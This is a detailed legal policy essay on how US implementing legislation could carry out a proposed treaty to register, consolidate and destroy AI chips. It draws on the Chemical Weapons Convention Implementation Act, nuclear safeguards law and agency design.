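# Drafting national laws to carry out a treaty on consolidating and destroying AI chips

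## What a chip treaty would require and why it needs a domestic statute

A treaty on AI chips would require governments to find the specialized processors that train and run artificial intelligence, move them to places that inspectors can visit, and in some cases destroy them. No such treaty exists. Proposals for one rely on the fact that developers need thousands of these expensive chips to build the most capable AI systems. A government that knows where the chips are and what they are running can therefore check whether anyone is building a system that the treaty forbids.

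Governments would sign the treaty, but companies own most of the chips. Ratifying an agreement between the United States and China would not normally change the property rights of a cloud provider in Virginia, which is not a party to it. A domestic statute, called implementing legislation, would give the treaty's obligations legal force against people and companies. It would have to specify what chip owners must report and by when, who may enter the data center, who pays for moving the chips, and what happens to owners who refuse.

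Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the fullest text for a drafter to work from, a model treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organization that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans AI training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and monitors those above 10^22. Article V provides for chip consolidation so that compliance with those limits can be checked.

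### Article V, step by step

The draft agreement measures hardware in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which Article II puts at 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. A covered chip cluster is a set of AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count together if they are in the same place, are joined by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or are networked to share work. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares that much hardware to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

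Scher and colleagues chose the 16-H100 threshold as a compromise. They estimate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would need 7.3 days to reach the monitored level of training and two years to reach the forbidden level, so an owner just under the threshold could do little harm quickly. A lower threshold would cover more chips, but clusters of fewer than 100 chips are already hard to find. The treaty's technical body could later change the threshold.

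Counting chips is easy in simple cases. A company with three servers in one building, each holding eight H100s, has 24 chips, worth roughly $750,000 at the 2025 price. The draft agreement lists this arrangement as an example of a covered cluster. A company with only two of these servers has exactly 16 chips and falls outside the definition, which requires more than 16.

If the company with three servers moves one of them to an office across town, neither site exceeds the threshold. The two sites also do not count as one cluster if they share no work and are linked only by an ordinary internet connection. But Article V forbids breaking up a set of chips to escape the definition, so whether the move is allowed depends on why the company made it. A statute that copies this rule will produce disputes about motive. The definition also does not mention owners. If two unrelated tenants each keep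 two such servers in the same building, 32 chips are in one place, and both tenants may be part of a covered cluster without knowing it. A statute with penalties has to specify who must report in such cases, even though a treaty can leave this open.

Within 120 days after the treaty enters into force, each government must locate and inventory every covered cluster in its jurisdiction and consolidate these clusters into facilities declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's technical organization. By the same deadline it must submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them, which it must then update at least every 90 days. It must also keep the number of sites small enough to monitor, and the technical body can request further consolidation.

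Any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad, requires at least 14 days' notice to the technical body and its approval before the chips move. Inspectors may watch the transfer. Emergency moves for safety or security can happen first, with notice given as soon as practicable. On a plain reading, the rule covers the moves that consolidation requires, so notice of a move that must happen by day 120 is due by day 106. The paragraph on transfers sets no minimum size, so read literally it would cover the sale of a single chip.

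Article V treats broken, surplus and retired chips as working chips until the technical body has coordinated certification of their destruction. Destroying a chip requires oversight, an approved method and a destruction certificate sent to the technical body. The owner may not salvage or resell parts without express permission.

The timetable is tight, and the register and the consolidation fall due on the same day, although a government cannot move chips that it has not found. A workable statute would therefore require owners to report their chips weeks before the treaty's deadline. Scher and colleagues consider a staged version, in which data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents come under the regime in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. They note that this would give states more opportunity to hide chips. Either way, a legislature that begins drafting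 after the treaty enters into force will spend the 120 days on debate. The statute needs to be enacted by the time the treaty enters into force, with its duties timed to begin when the treaty does.

### Monitoring, moving and destroying

Under the draft agreement's consolidation rules, a large data center and its chips can stay where they are, under private ownership, if the owner accepts monitoring. Inspectors would confirm that the chips are being used for non-AI work or permitted AI work, such as running older models. The owner would keep any income from these uses but lose some privacy and the freedom to train large new models. According to MIRI's summary of Article VII, a facility must shut down if inspectors cannot verify its chips.

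Smaller holdings are more likely to be moved. A lab with 24 or 200 chips might have to send them to a larger data center and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this overly onerous, because cloud computing customers already work that way. The comparison is fair for remote use but weaker for possession. A cloud customer picks its provider and can leave, whereas the lab would have bought its chips and then lost physical control of them by government order.

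Destruction is the heaviest burden, but Article V only regulates how chips are destroyed after their owners retire them. It does not order the destruction of any working chip. Under other parts of the draft, according to MIRI, the coalition's Executive Council might require a state to give up AI hardware after a confirmed violation. A different treaty might require governments to destroy working chips from the outset.

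Owners whose chips are monitored will object to searches and limits on use, owners ordered to relocate their chips will object to losing possession, and owners whose chips are destroyed will object to a loss that no later ruling can undo. If a statute authorized monitoring, relocation and destruction under a single power to "consolidate", the owner with the strongest case could put the whole scheme at risk. Separate powers, each with its own procedure, would limit the effect of losing a lawsuit.

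### Why ratification would not bind an owner

The US Constitution describes treaties as part of the supreme law of the land, but courts have long held that only some of them, called self-executing treaties, automatically take effect as federal law upon ratification. A non-self-executing treaty binds the United States toward other countries but gives domestic courts nothing to enforce until Congress passes a statute.

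The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated a treaty on consular relations by failing to inform 51 named Mexican nationals of their rights. It also ruled that their convictions needed review. José Medellín, on death row in Texas for murder, was one of them. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to give effect to the ruling. The Texas courts refused, because state law barred his second application for review of his conviction, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal.

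The Court began with the text of the United Nations Charter, in which each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The majority read this as a promise of future action by the political branches, and observed that the clause does not provide that the United States "shall" or "must" comply. It found further support in the Charter's only remedy for a breach, recourse to the Security Council, which is diplomatic. Three dissenting justices would have treated the judgment as enforceable federal law. The majority also rejected the President's memorandum, reasoning that Congress must pass a law to give a non-self-executing treaty domestic effect, although the President may use other lawful means to comply.

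Most of Article V would probably not be self-executing. Its main duties (to ensure, locate, inventory, consolidate and submit) fall on "each Party", meaning the government, and no sentence directs a chip owner to do anything. A litigant could still argue that a few more absolute phrases are self-executing, such as the rule that the technical body "must approve" a transfer before it proceeds. The Senate can easily remove the doubt by consenting to the treaty on the understanding that these provisions are not self-executing. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023) explains that the Supreme Court has also treated a provision as non-self-executing where the Senate consented on that understanding.

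Two parts of the scheme, spending and criminal penalties, would need a statute however the treaty was worded. Lower courts, including a federal appeals court in Washington in *Edwards v. Carter* (1978), have said that a treaty cannot by itself spend federal money because the Constitution gives that power to Congress. In *Hopson v. Kreps* (1980), another appeals court wrote that treaty rules penalizing individuals require domestic legislation. The Supreme Court has not ruled directly on either point, but a careful drafter would not rely on the treaty alone. Without a statute, prosecutors would have no secure legal basis for charging an owner who hides a cluster, and the government would have no money to transport or store the chips that other owners hand over.

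The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States takes on its international obligations whether or not a treaty is self-executing, and may be in default if Congress fails to act. On day 121, the United States could therefore be in breach of the treaty even if every chip owner in the country was obeying domestic law.

A treaty in the constitutional sense needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and its implementing statute must then pass both houses. The President could instead make a congressional-executive agreement, which Congress approves through the ordinary legislative process. One bill could then both approve and implement the agreement.

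Congress's power to pass such a statute is reasonably secure. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that Congress may implement a valid treaty even on matters that might otherwise be reserved to the states. Some judges and scholars doubt the reasoning, but the holding stands, and a law on chips traded across state lines could probably rest on the commerce power as well. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors had charged a woman under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 for spreading toxic chemicals on the mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor thumb burn. The Court did not overturn *Holland* but read the Act narrowly, presuming that Congress had not meant to take over the policing of local crime. If Congress wants a chip statute to cover chips in a university basement, it should write that explicitly into the text.

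No treaty, however, can authorize what the Constitution forbids. Chip owners would keep their constitutional rights against the implementing statute in full.

### What an owner could do in court

If the company with three servers is ordered to send them to a monitored facility, it might first ask for money. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires just compensation when government action counts as acquiring private property. Outright seizure clearly qualifies, but a limit on what the chips may run is much more debatable. Scher and colleagues suggest using the Takings Clause to consolidate chips in the United States. A dispute over the price need not delay the transfer.

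A company could delay the process by getting an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. A preliminary injunction applies while the case is pending. With a 120-day deadline, it may be the company's best legal option, because a pause of a few months could put the United States in breach even if the government eventually wins. Whether a guarantee of compensation makes such an order harder to get is among the most important questions for the statute's design.

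The company could also challenge the regulation behind the order. Congress usually leaves some details to an agency, which it authorizes to issue rules with the force of law. The agency usually publishes a proposal, considers public comments and then issues a final rule. This process, called notice and comment, often takes a year or more. A statute that leaves its essentials to ordinary rulemaking would therefore miss the treaty deadline even before anyone sued, unless Congress passed it well ahead of time or allowed faster rulemaking.

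In judicial review, judges examine whether the agency stayed within its statute, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons, and whether the statute itself is constitutional. Congress has considerable control over where and how quickly this review happens, but much less over whether courts hear constitutional claims.

### The diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China discussed AI in 2026 but did not agree on any treaty text. After a summit in Beijing in May, Donald Trump told reporters that he and Xi Jinping had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026). Nvidia's H200 chips also came up at the summit. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments had held a first AI dialogue by the time Xi visited Washington in September,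 though Trump was rejecting guardrails in public.

That visit produced a thin written commitment. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments, which set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House's name for the dialogue, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, can mislead because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese statement uses "AI" in the same places.

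Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Washington had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before. The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By the end of the month, neither side had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In September, the leaders had also confirmed a further meeting in 2026, at a summit in the United States.

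All of this falls far short of a register of serial numbers. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and they repeated this when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). MIRI's sketch of a path to adoption is gradual. It includes secure channels between officials fairly early on, and the September incident channel at least resembles those. Even before that step, both countries would begin tracking AI hardware at home, which either could require by law without waiting for a treaty.

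## What the chemical weapons and nuclear safeguards laws offer as models

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 carries out a treaty by letting international inspectors into private American companies. The convention bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, but some of the chemicals it covers also go into pharmaceuticals, inks, pesticides and fire retardants. It therefore requires governments to declare ordinary chemical plants and open some of them to inspectors from the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Act passed those obligations on to American companies. AI chips pose much the same problem, since hardware that could train a forbidden model also has lawful commercial uses.

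### The 1998 Act, title by title

The U.S. Act has six titles. Title I makes the State Department the National Authority, lets companies sue the United States for money, and forbids the government to require anyone to waive constitutional rights in return for a contract or benefit. Title II makes it a crime to produce, own or use a chemical weapon. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A chip statute could not easily copy this test, because the draft agreement counts chips by capacity, regardless of the owner's intent.

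Title III covers inspections. It requires written notice to the owner and government escorts for the inspectors, limits what they may examine, and requires a warrant if the owner refuses. Title IV requires records and reports and protects the business information in them. Title V sets penalties for obstructing inspectors or failing to report, and covers court challenges.

Title VI contains miscellaneous provisions, one of which, section 603, matters for chips. A bankruptcy filing normally freezes most legal action against the debtor. Section 603 allows a government regulator or an organization acting under the convention to take enforcement action despite the freeze. Because cloud companies can also go bankrupt, a chip statute would need a similar clause covering the draft agreement's Coalition Technical Body.

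### The bargain of 1997

The protections for companies go back to a deal in the Senate, which consented to the convention on April 24, 1997, by 74 votes to 26. Supporters and opponents had agreed on 28 conditions, which the U.S. Senate (1997) made binding on the President. The conditions are almost as long as the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. Condition 28 required a warrant whenever an owner refused an inspection, and condition 18 kept samples collected in the United States out of foreign laboratories. Under condition 16, if an OPCW employee willfully disclosed an American company's confidential information and caused it a loss, the organization had 270 days to waive that person's immunity. Otherwise the United States would withhold half of its annual contribution until the matter was settled.

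Industry's main fear was the loss of trade secrets. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, said that some trade-off between verification and protecting trade secrets was unavoidable, but it thought companies could reduce the risk by preparing in advance. The main chemical and pharmaceutical associations endorsed the convention's confidentiality measures and supported ratification, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bowman 2002), a Congressional Research Service report. Chip owners would have less reason to be so accommodating, because the convention required chemical companies to provide information and access but let them keep their chemicals.

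The Clinton administration's bill favored inspectors much more than the law Congress passed. As introduced on April 17, 1997, the U.S. Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997* (1997), or S. 610, would have barred courts from issuing injunctions that limited inspections. It contained no compensation clause. It exempted all information reported by companies from the Freedom of Information Act, gave the lead agency subpoena power, and set a maximum of two years in prison for obstructing inspectors or failing to report.

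The Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote the bill in about a month. Its version dropped the subpoena power and the ban on injunctions, cut the maximum prison term to one year, and limited secrecy to confidential business information. Owners could withhold consent to an inspection "for any reason or no reason" and claim compensation in the Court of Federal Claims if inspectors or officials took their property. The committee also left out a severability clause, which would have kept the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part. A chip statute should have one because owners are likely to challenge many of its provisions.

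Senators explained the changes on May 23, in a debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997* (1997). Orrin Hatch, the committee's chairman, said the compensation, warrant and confidentiality provisions protected constitutional rights. Patrick Leahy supported the bill but worried about its treatment of trade secrets. Once a company presented basic evidence that inspectors had taken or leaked its secrets, the government would have to disprove the claim. Leahy hoped the scheme would not become "a surer bet than the lottery", because he thought the government might simply settle weak claims.

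Section 307 of the US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, a right the convention does not give governments. Joseph Biden, then a senator, objected to the clause before it became law. He predicted that "the Chinese will seize upon the precedent" to weaken inspections everywhere. His objection would be even stronger for a chip treaty led by the United States and China.

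Drafters of a chip law would most want to reverse the deletion of the clause barring injunctions, since an injunction could outlast the 120-day deadline. Congress considered such a clause in 1997 and passed the law without it. That clause covered inspections, which leave owners in possession of their property, so a ban on injunctions against removing or destroying property would probably meet more resistance.

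### Bound for three years before the law worked

The Senate passed the rewritten bill on the day of that debate, 24 days after the convention entered into force. It took another 17 months to become law, though its text did not change again. Bowman recounts that the House attached the text to a bill on sanctions over Iran's missile program, that President Clinton vetoed that bill in June 1998 because of the sanctions, and that Congress finally put the text into a large spending law that October. Biden had hoped to fix the parts he disliked in negotiations between the two chambers, but these never took place because the House did not change the text.

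More delay followed because the Act left the President to assign the writing of the reporting rules by executive order, and the order took eight months. S. 610 had given that work to the Commerce Department. The Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999) gives the official dates for ratification, the Act and the rules. An official chronology from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs industry inspections, dates the first inspection to May 2000.

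| Date | Step | Days after entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| April 25, 1997 | United States ratifies the convention | 4 days before |
| April 29, 1997 | Convention enters into force | 0 |
| May 23, 1997 | Senate passes the final text of the bill | 24 |
| October 21, 1998 | The 1998 Act becomes law | 540 |
| June 25, 1999 | Executive order assigns the rulemaking | 787 |
| July 21, 1999 | Commerce proposes industry rules | 813 |
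| December 30, 1999 | Commerce issues the rules | 975 |
| March 30, 2000 | Companies' first declarations fall due | 1,066 |
| May 2000 | First industry inspection | about 1,100 |

The United States was bound by the convention for 540 days without a statute and for 975 days without rules telling companies what to declare. Three years passed before an inspector entered an American plant under the convention's industry provisions.

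The United States missed the July 1997 deadline for industry declarations and was then in technical non-compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*. The OPCW had scheduled inspections in the United States for 1999. When these did not take place, it moved some of them to other countries, which resented having their industries inspected more often than America's. By May 2000, OPCW inspectors had made more than 300 visits to industrial sites outside the United States, some of them owned by foreign subsidiaries of American companies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000).

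The Commerce Department, citing a lack of money and staff, planned to host far fewer inspections than the OPCW wanted, and never more than one team at a time. The workload was small compared with what a chip treaty would require. The department had told Congress to expect declarations from about 2,000 plant sites, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) counted roughly one inspection a month after the first. Congress would have to fund the draft agreement's chip register and monitoring before the treaty starts.

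### The Additional Protocol: statute first

With nuclear inspections, the United States did the opposite and passed its implementing law before the agreement took effect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards agreements to check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. An Additional Protocol gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access, including visits at short notice. The United States signed its protocol on June 12, 1998, and the Senate consented in March 2004. The implementing act became law on December 18, 2006, as the second title of the *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006*. The protocol entered into force 750 days later, on January 6, 2009, according to the IAEA's *US Additional Protocol Enters into Force*.

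The Senate's conditions explain part of the difference. In 2004 the Senate required the President to certify that procedures were in place to protect sensitive national security information during inspections. To meet that condition, five departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to adopt procedures and regulations, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Ratifies Additional Protocol*. None of the 28 conditions the Senate attached to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 made ratification wait for an implementing statute.

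Timing also mattered. The chemical convention was due to take effect on April 29, 1997, 180 days after the sixty-fifth country ratified, whether or not the United States was ready. Clinton ratified it four days earlier so that the United States would be an original party. The protocol took effect when the United States notified the IAEA, so the government could wait until it was ready.

Waiting also did little harm, because the United States already had nuclear weapons and World Nuclear News' *US Additional Protocol enters into force* describes the protocol as "largely symbolic" for it. A chip treaty meant to stop an imminent danger could hardly take more than ten years from signature to entry into force, as the protocol did. The protocol is therefore a precedent for the United States legislating first, but not for doing so quickly.

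The nuclear safeguards model is a better guide on military exceptions than the chemical weapons one. Article 1.b of the U.S. Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency contains a national security exclusion, so the United States can use that exclusion without breaking the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 instead lets the President refuse inspections, a power the convention does not recognize. If the United States wants to keep inspectors away from certain military chips, it should negotiate that exception into the treaty.

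### What a 120-day clock would require

If the chemical convention had carried the draft agreement's 120-day deadline, the deadline would have fallen on August 27, 1997, when the bill had passed only one chamber. Having the statute ready on the first day would not have been enough, since the Commerce Department issued its rules 435 days after the 1998 Act. Even the nuclear protocol left some work for later. In his certification, published in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, Bush (2008) promised the rules on the national security exclusion within 180 days after ratification, which would be too late under the chip timetable.

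The safest order is therefore to pass the statute, issue the rules, hire the staff, and only then ratify. The statute's duties can wait to take effect until the treaty does, like the criminal title of S. 610, which was to take effect on the date the convention entered into force for the United States. The Senate could hold the President to this order by making it a condition of its consent to the treaty that the statute and the main rules be in place before ratification.

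The drawback is that China and the United States might each wait for the other. A chip treaty could address this by having both governments ratify on the same day, once each has shown the other a finished statute. That would delay the treaty's start but leave the 120 days for finding and moving chips.

### Government title to fissionable material

None of these laws requires a law-abiding owner to give up property. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the closer American model for that. Section 5 made all fissionable material under American jurisdiction the property of a new government body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The term covered plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that the Commission later found could release substantial energy in a chain reaction.

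The statute itself transferred title, so the Commission did not need a separate order against each owner. Anyone who lost title had a right to just compensation, including the owner of a substance that the Commission later added to the definition. The Commission could let a former owner keep possession of the material, but not title.

A chip statute could use the same method. If title passed automatically on a fixed date, the government would not need thousands of seizure orders that owners might try to block, and most of the remaining disputes would be about price. The split between title and possession would suit a large data center that stays where it is. The company would keep running the chips, but the government would own them and so could set the terms of use.

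However, buying the chips in a single data center with 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each. A statute that only imposed monitoring would let the company keep title to the chips and might cost the Treasury far less, depending on whether courts treated the limits on use as a taking.

The 1946 Act is a weak practical precedent because there was very little to collect. The Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb program, had produced nearly all of the country's fissionable material, and there was no commercial market for it. The Commission did not have to find thousands of reluctant owners or value equipment that businesses used every day. Uranium ore was more like AI chips in that it had private owners and commercial uses. Congress left the ore in private hands, required a license for most transfers once it was out of the ground, and gave the Commission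 power to demand reports and to buy or condemn supplies.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to own reactors but required them to lease the enriched fuel from the government. In August 1964 Congress let companies own the fuel under license, and the leases for power reactors ended by 1973. The federal government continued to control the material through licensing and inspection. This suggests that a chip statute could require the transfer of title only for chips that must be moved or destroyed and rely on licenses for the rest.

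### What the models lack

The United States government owned the chemical weapons it destroyed under the convention, so their destruction sets no precedent for taking or destroying private property. The 1998 Act does allow the government to take private property through forfeiture, but only for offenses such as making chemical weapons or leaking protected business information. A company that lawfully makes pesticides from a listed chemical keeps its stock. The nuclear protocol likewise gives the IAEA access to information and sites but does not transfer ownership of nuclear fuel.

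Neither law, then, provided for collecting a lawful mass-market product from thousands of owners, or dealt with property as mobile as a server. A chemical plant can't be moved before inspectors arrive, but two people with a van can move eight H100s overnight. A drafter can adapt the 1998 Act's provisions on reports, confidentiality and inspections fairly directly, but the powers to freeze, move and destroy chips will have to draw on other areas of law, including export controls, condemnation and forfeiture.

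## Choosing the agency in charge

No single American agency now does all the work that a chip treaty would create. The government would have to deal with the treaty body, write the detailed rules, keep the register of chips and escort foreign inspectors. It would also have to store the chips that owners hand over, destroy some of them, pay the owners and prosecute people who hide hardware. A statute can give all eight jobs to one agency or divide them among several departments, as the 1998 Act did.

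### State, Commerce and the FBI under the 1998 Act

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member country to name a National Authority. The U.S. Congress gave that role to the State Department in section 101 of the Act because State already handled relations with international organizations. State must authorize every inspection under the convention in the United States. It must also coordinate with a group made up of the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments, the Attorney General and any other agency heads the President adds. State needed their help because Defense held the chemical stockpile, Commerce regulated exports by chemical companies, and the Justice Department would prosecute offenders.

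Section 101 left the President to decide who would write the rules for industry. The executive order making that decision took eight months, and the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Signs Order for CWC Implementation* attributes about six of them to a dispute over jurisdiction between the State and Commerce Departments.

*Executive Order 13128* (Federal Register, 1999) gives duties to both the Commerce and State departments. Commerce writes the reporting rules for industry and obtains warrants when owners refuse inspections. State sets the date for those rules and must approve them before Commerce issues them. Any investigation that turns up a possible chemical weapons crime goes to the FBI. The order also lets several departments help private plants complete their reports and prepare for inspections. A small company with 24 AI chips would probably welcome similar help.

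Section 303 of the Act controls who may accompany the inspectors. An FBI special agent must join every visit, employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration may not, and the number of American officials must stay at the minimum necessary. The Act does not explain these rules. The FBI is probably included because foreign inspectors could use a visit to spy, and the FBI is responsible for catching spies inside the United States. Environmental and safety officials are probably excluded because they could look for unrelated violations, and a plant manager who feared a fine would be more likely to refuse entry. The limit on numbers is probably there because a small escort team disrupts the plant less and sees fewer trade secrets.

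A data center operator might have the same worry about its permits for backup generators, so a chip statute could keep the ban on environmental and safety officials. Export enforcement is a harder case because Commerce, which would probably supply the escorts, also investigates chip smuggling. If escorts could report everything they saw, more owners would refuse consent and the government would need more warrants. But a complete ban on reporting would force escorts to ignore evidence about the chips the treaty covers. A reasonable compromise would let them report undeclared or smuggled chips but not, for example, the company's tax problems.

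The Act is much less helpful on custody, destruction and payment. It lets the Attorney General ask any agency to help store or destroy property seized from offenders, but it creates no office to hold law-abiding owners' property or to pay them. An owner who wants compensation must notify State a year before suing, and State spends that year seeking redress by diplomacy and other means. The delay makes some sense if a foreign inspector has leaked a company's secrets, but little if the United States itself has taken the company's servers.

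### Commerce has the expertise but not the staff

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the best existing candidate to write the rules and keep the register. It runs industry inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and already regulates AI hardware through export controls. On November 16, 2026, it issued new controls on advanced semiconductors and on some foreign data centers that offer remote access to computing power, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Its officials therefore have practice defining the kind of hardware a treaty would cover.

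The bureau is small for the job. Its fiscal 2026 budget is $235 million (Torres 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). The chips in one data center with 100,000 H100s would cost about 13 times that at 2025 prices. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions, that its resources were "spread too thin", and that it should be "orders of magnitude larger" (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

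The administration asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions across the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for fiscal 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The Department of Commerce (2026) describes the request as a $215 million increase. The enforcement unit would grow to 669 positions, but to work on export cases rather than to run a domestic chip register.

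Nobody knows how many American sites hold covered clusters, but suppose there are 2,000, the number of plant sites that Commerce once expected to file chemical declarations. If three officials spent three working days on each site, including travel, the visits would take 18,000 working days of staff time. Finishing them in 120 days, which contain about 85 working days, would occupy 212 people full time. That is 71 percent of the enforcement unit's positions, and it assumes that visits could begin on the first day.

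More money would not solve all of the bureau's problems. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in *Export Controls* (2025) that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan. Its last bureau-wide planning effort dated from 2016. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of its 585 funded positions were vacant.

### State, Energy and Defense

The State Department would again be the natural choice for dealing with the treaty body. It is less suited to the domestic work, which would involve handling thousands of corporate filings and moving many truckloads of chips.

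The Energy Department is better suited to custody. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, already moves weapons and nuclear material by road under armed guard. The department's laboratories also employ people who understand large computers. But those laboratories run some of the world's biggest supercomputers, so the department would be regulating its own covered chips. A statute could address this conflict of interest by having another department inspect Energy's machines.

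The Defense Department has warehouses, guards and transport, but it would have an even stronger interest in exempting its own hardware. The Posse Comitatus Act also generally bars using the Army to enforce domestic law unless Congress allows it. The 1998 Act lets the Attorney General request military help in an emergency involving a chemical weapon. A chip statute could include a similar power for cases where an owner forcibly resists collection, but civilians should handle routine collection.

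### The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence with an expert advisory board. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would have to submit plans to the department before building advanced systems and get its approval before releasing them. The new department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called the extent of the bill's support unclear.

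The bill is mainly about AI systems, not the chips that run them. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes an agency that would monitor frontier models and supervise both the removal of dangerous capabilities and "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". Its only reference to hardware is to export controls, which it lists among the policies for stopping superintelligence abroad. It does not mention a chip register, custody of servers or compensation for their owners. Destroying a model could mean deleting files and leaving every chip in place, so the agency would need separate powers to carry out a treaty like the draft agreement.

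An earlier Sanders bill, which deals more directly with hardware, would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safety legislation. The U.S. Senate (2026) sent it to committee on March 25. According to Congress.wiki's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, the Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center and could use inspections and subpoenas to check the data. Commerce would block some exports of AI hardware. Energy's reports could be the start of a register, although the bill would not collect existing chips.

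A chip statute could borrow one useful idea from the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until the new department is running and has issued its rules. Companies that want to resume work would then have a reason to help the department get started. Under the 1998 Act, by contrast, companies had no declarations to file until Commerce finished its rules. A chip statute could ban sales and transfers of covered chips from the first day and allow exceptions once the agency is ready.

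A new department would still be a poor fit for a 120-day deadline. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of its 2002 statute, but it took over 22 existing agencies and their staff. An AI department could take people from BIS and Energy in the same way, but this would mean reorganizing them just as the treaty's deadline approached.

### How a bad structure invites lawsuits

An owner who cannot show that an order violates its property rights may still argue that the wrong agency issued it. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so Commerce could not rely on its own view of what "consolidate" allows. Dividing a subject between departments adds to the risk that a court will reject an order. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the Supreme Court rejected the Attorney General's attempt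 to stop doctors from prescribing lethal drugs under Oregon's assisted-suicide law, partly because Congress had left medical judgments to the health secretary.

Two agencies can also give an owner incompatible instructions. Suppose Commerce forbids a company to move its 24 chips until an inspector has recorded them, and Energy orders it to deliver them by Friday. If no inspector comes by then, the company cannot obey both orders, and a judge would have good reason to block at least one. GAO found a milder version of this problem in export licensing. Officials at other agencies said BIS had sometimes removed license conditions that they had all agreed on, and had done so without consulting them. BIS said the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. A chip statute could reduce this risk by having one office issue every order to owners.

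The appointment of the official who signs the order also matters. The Constitution requires the President and Senate to appoint senior federal officers, although Congress may let department heads appoint junior ones. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court ordered a new hearing for an investment adviser because agency staff, rather than the commissioners, had appointed the judge in the case. Repeating a hearing on a relocation order could use up most of the 120 days.

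A new department's orders would be especially vulnerable to legal challenge, because the department might start under an acting head. In 2020 a federal judge in New York ruled that Chad Wolf was not lawfully serving as acting secretary of homeland security, and that his memo restricting a program for young immigrants was therefore invalid. Officials of the treaty body would have no American appointment, so even where the draft agreement requires their approval for a transfer, an American officer should issue the order that binds the owner.

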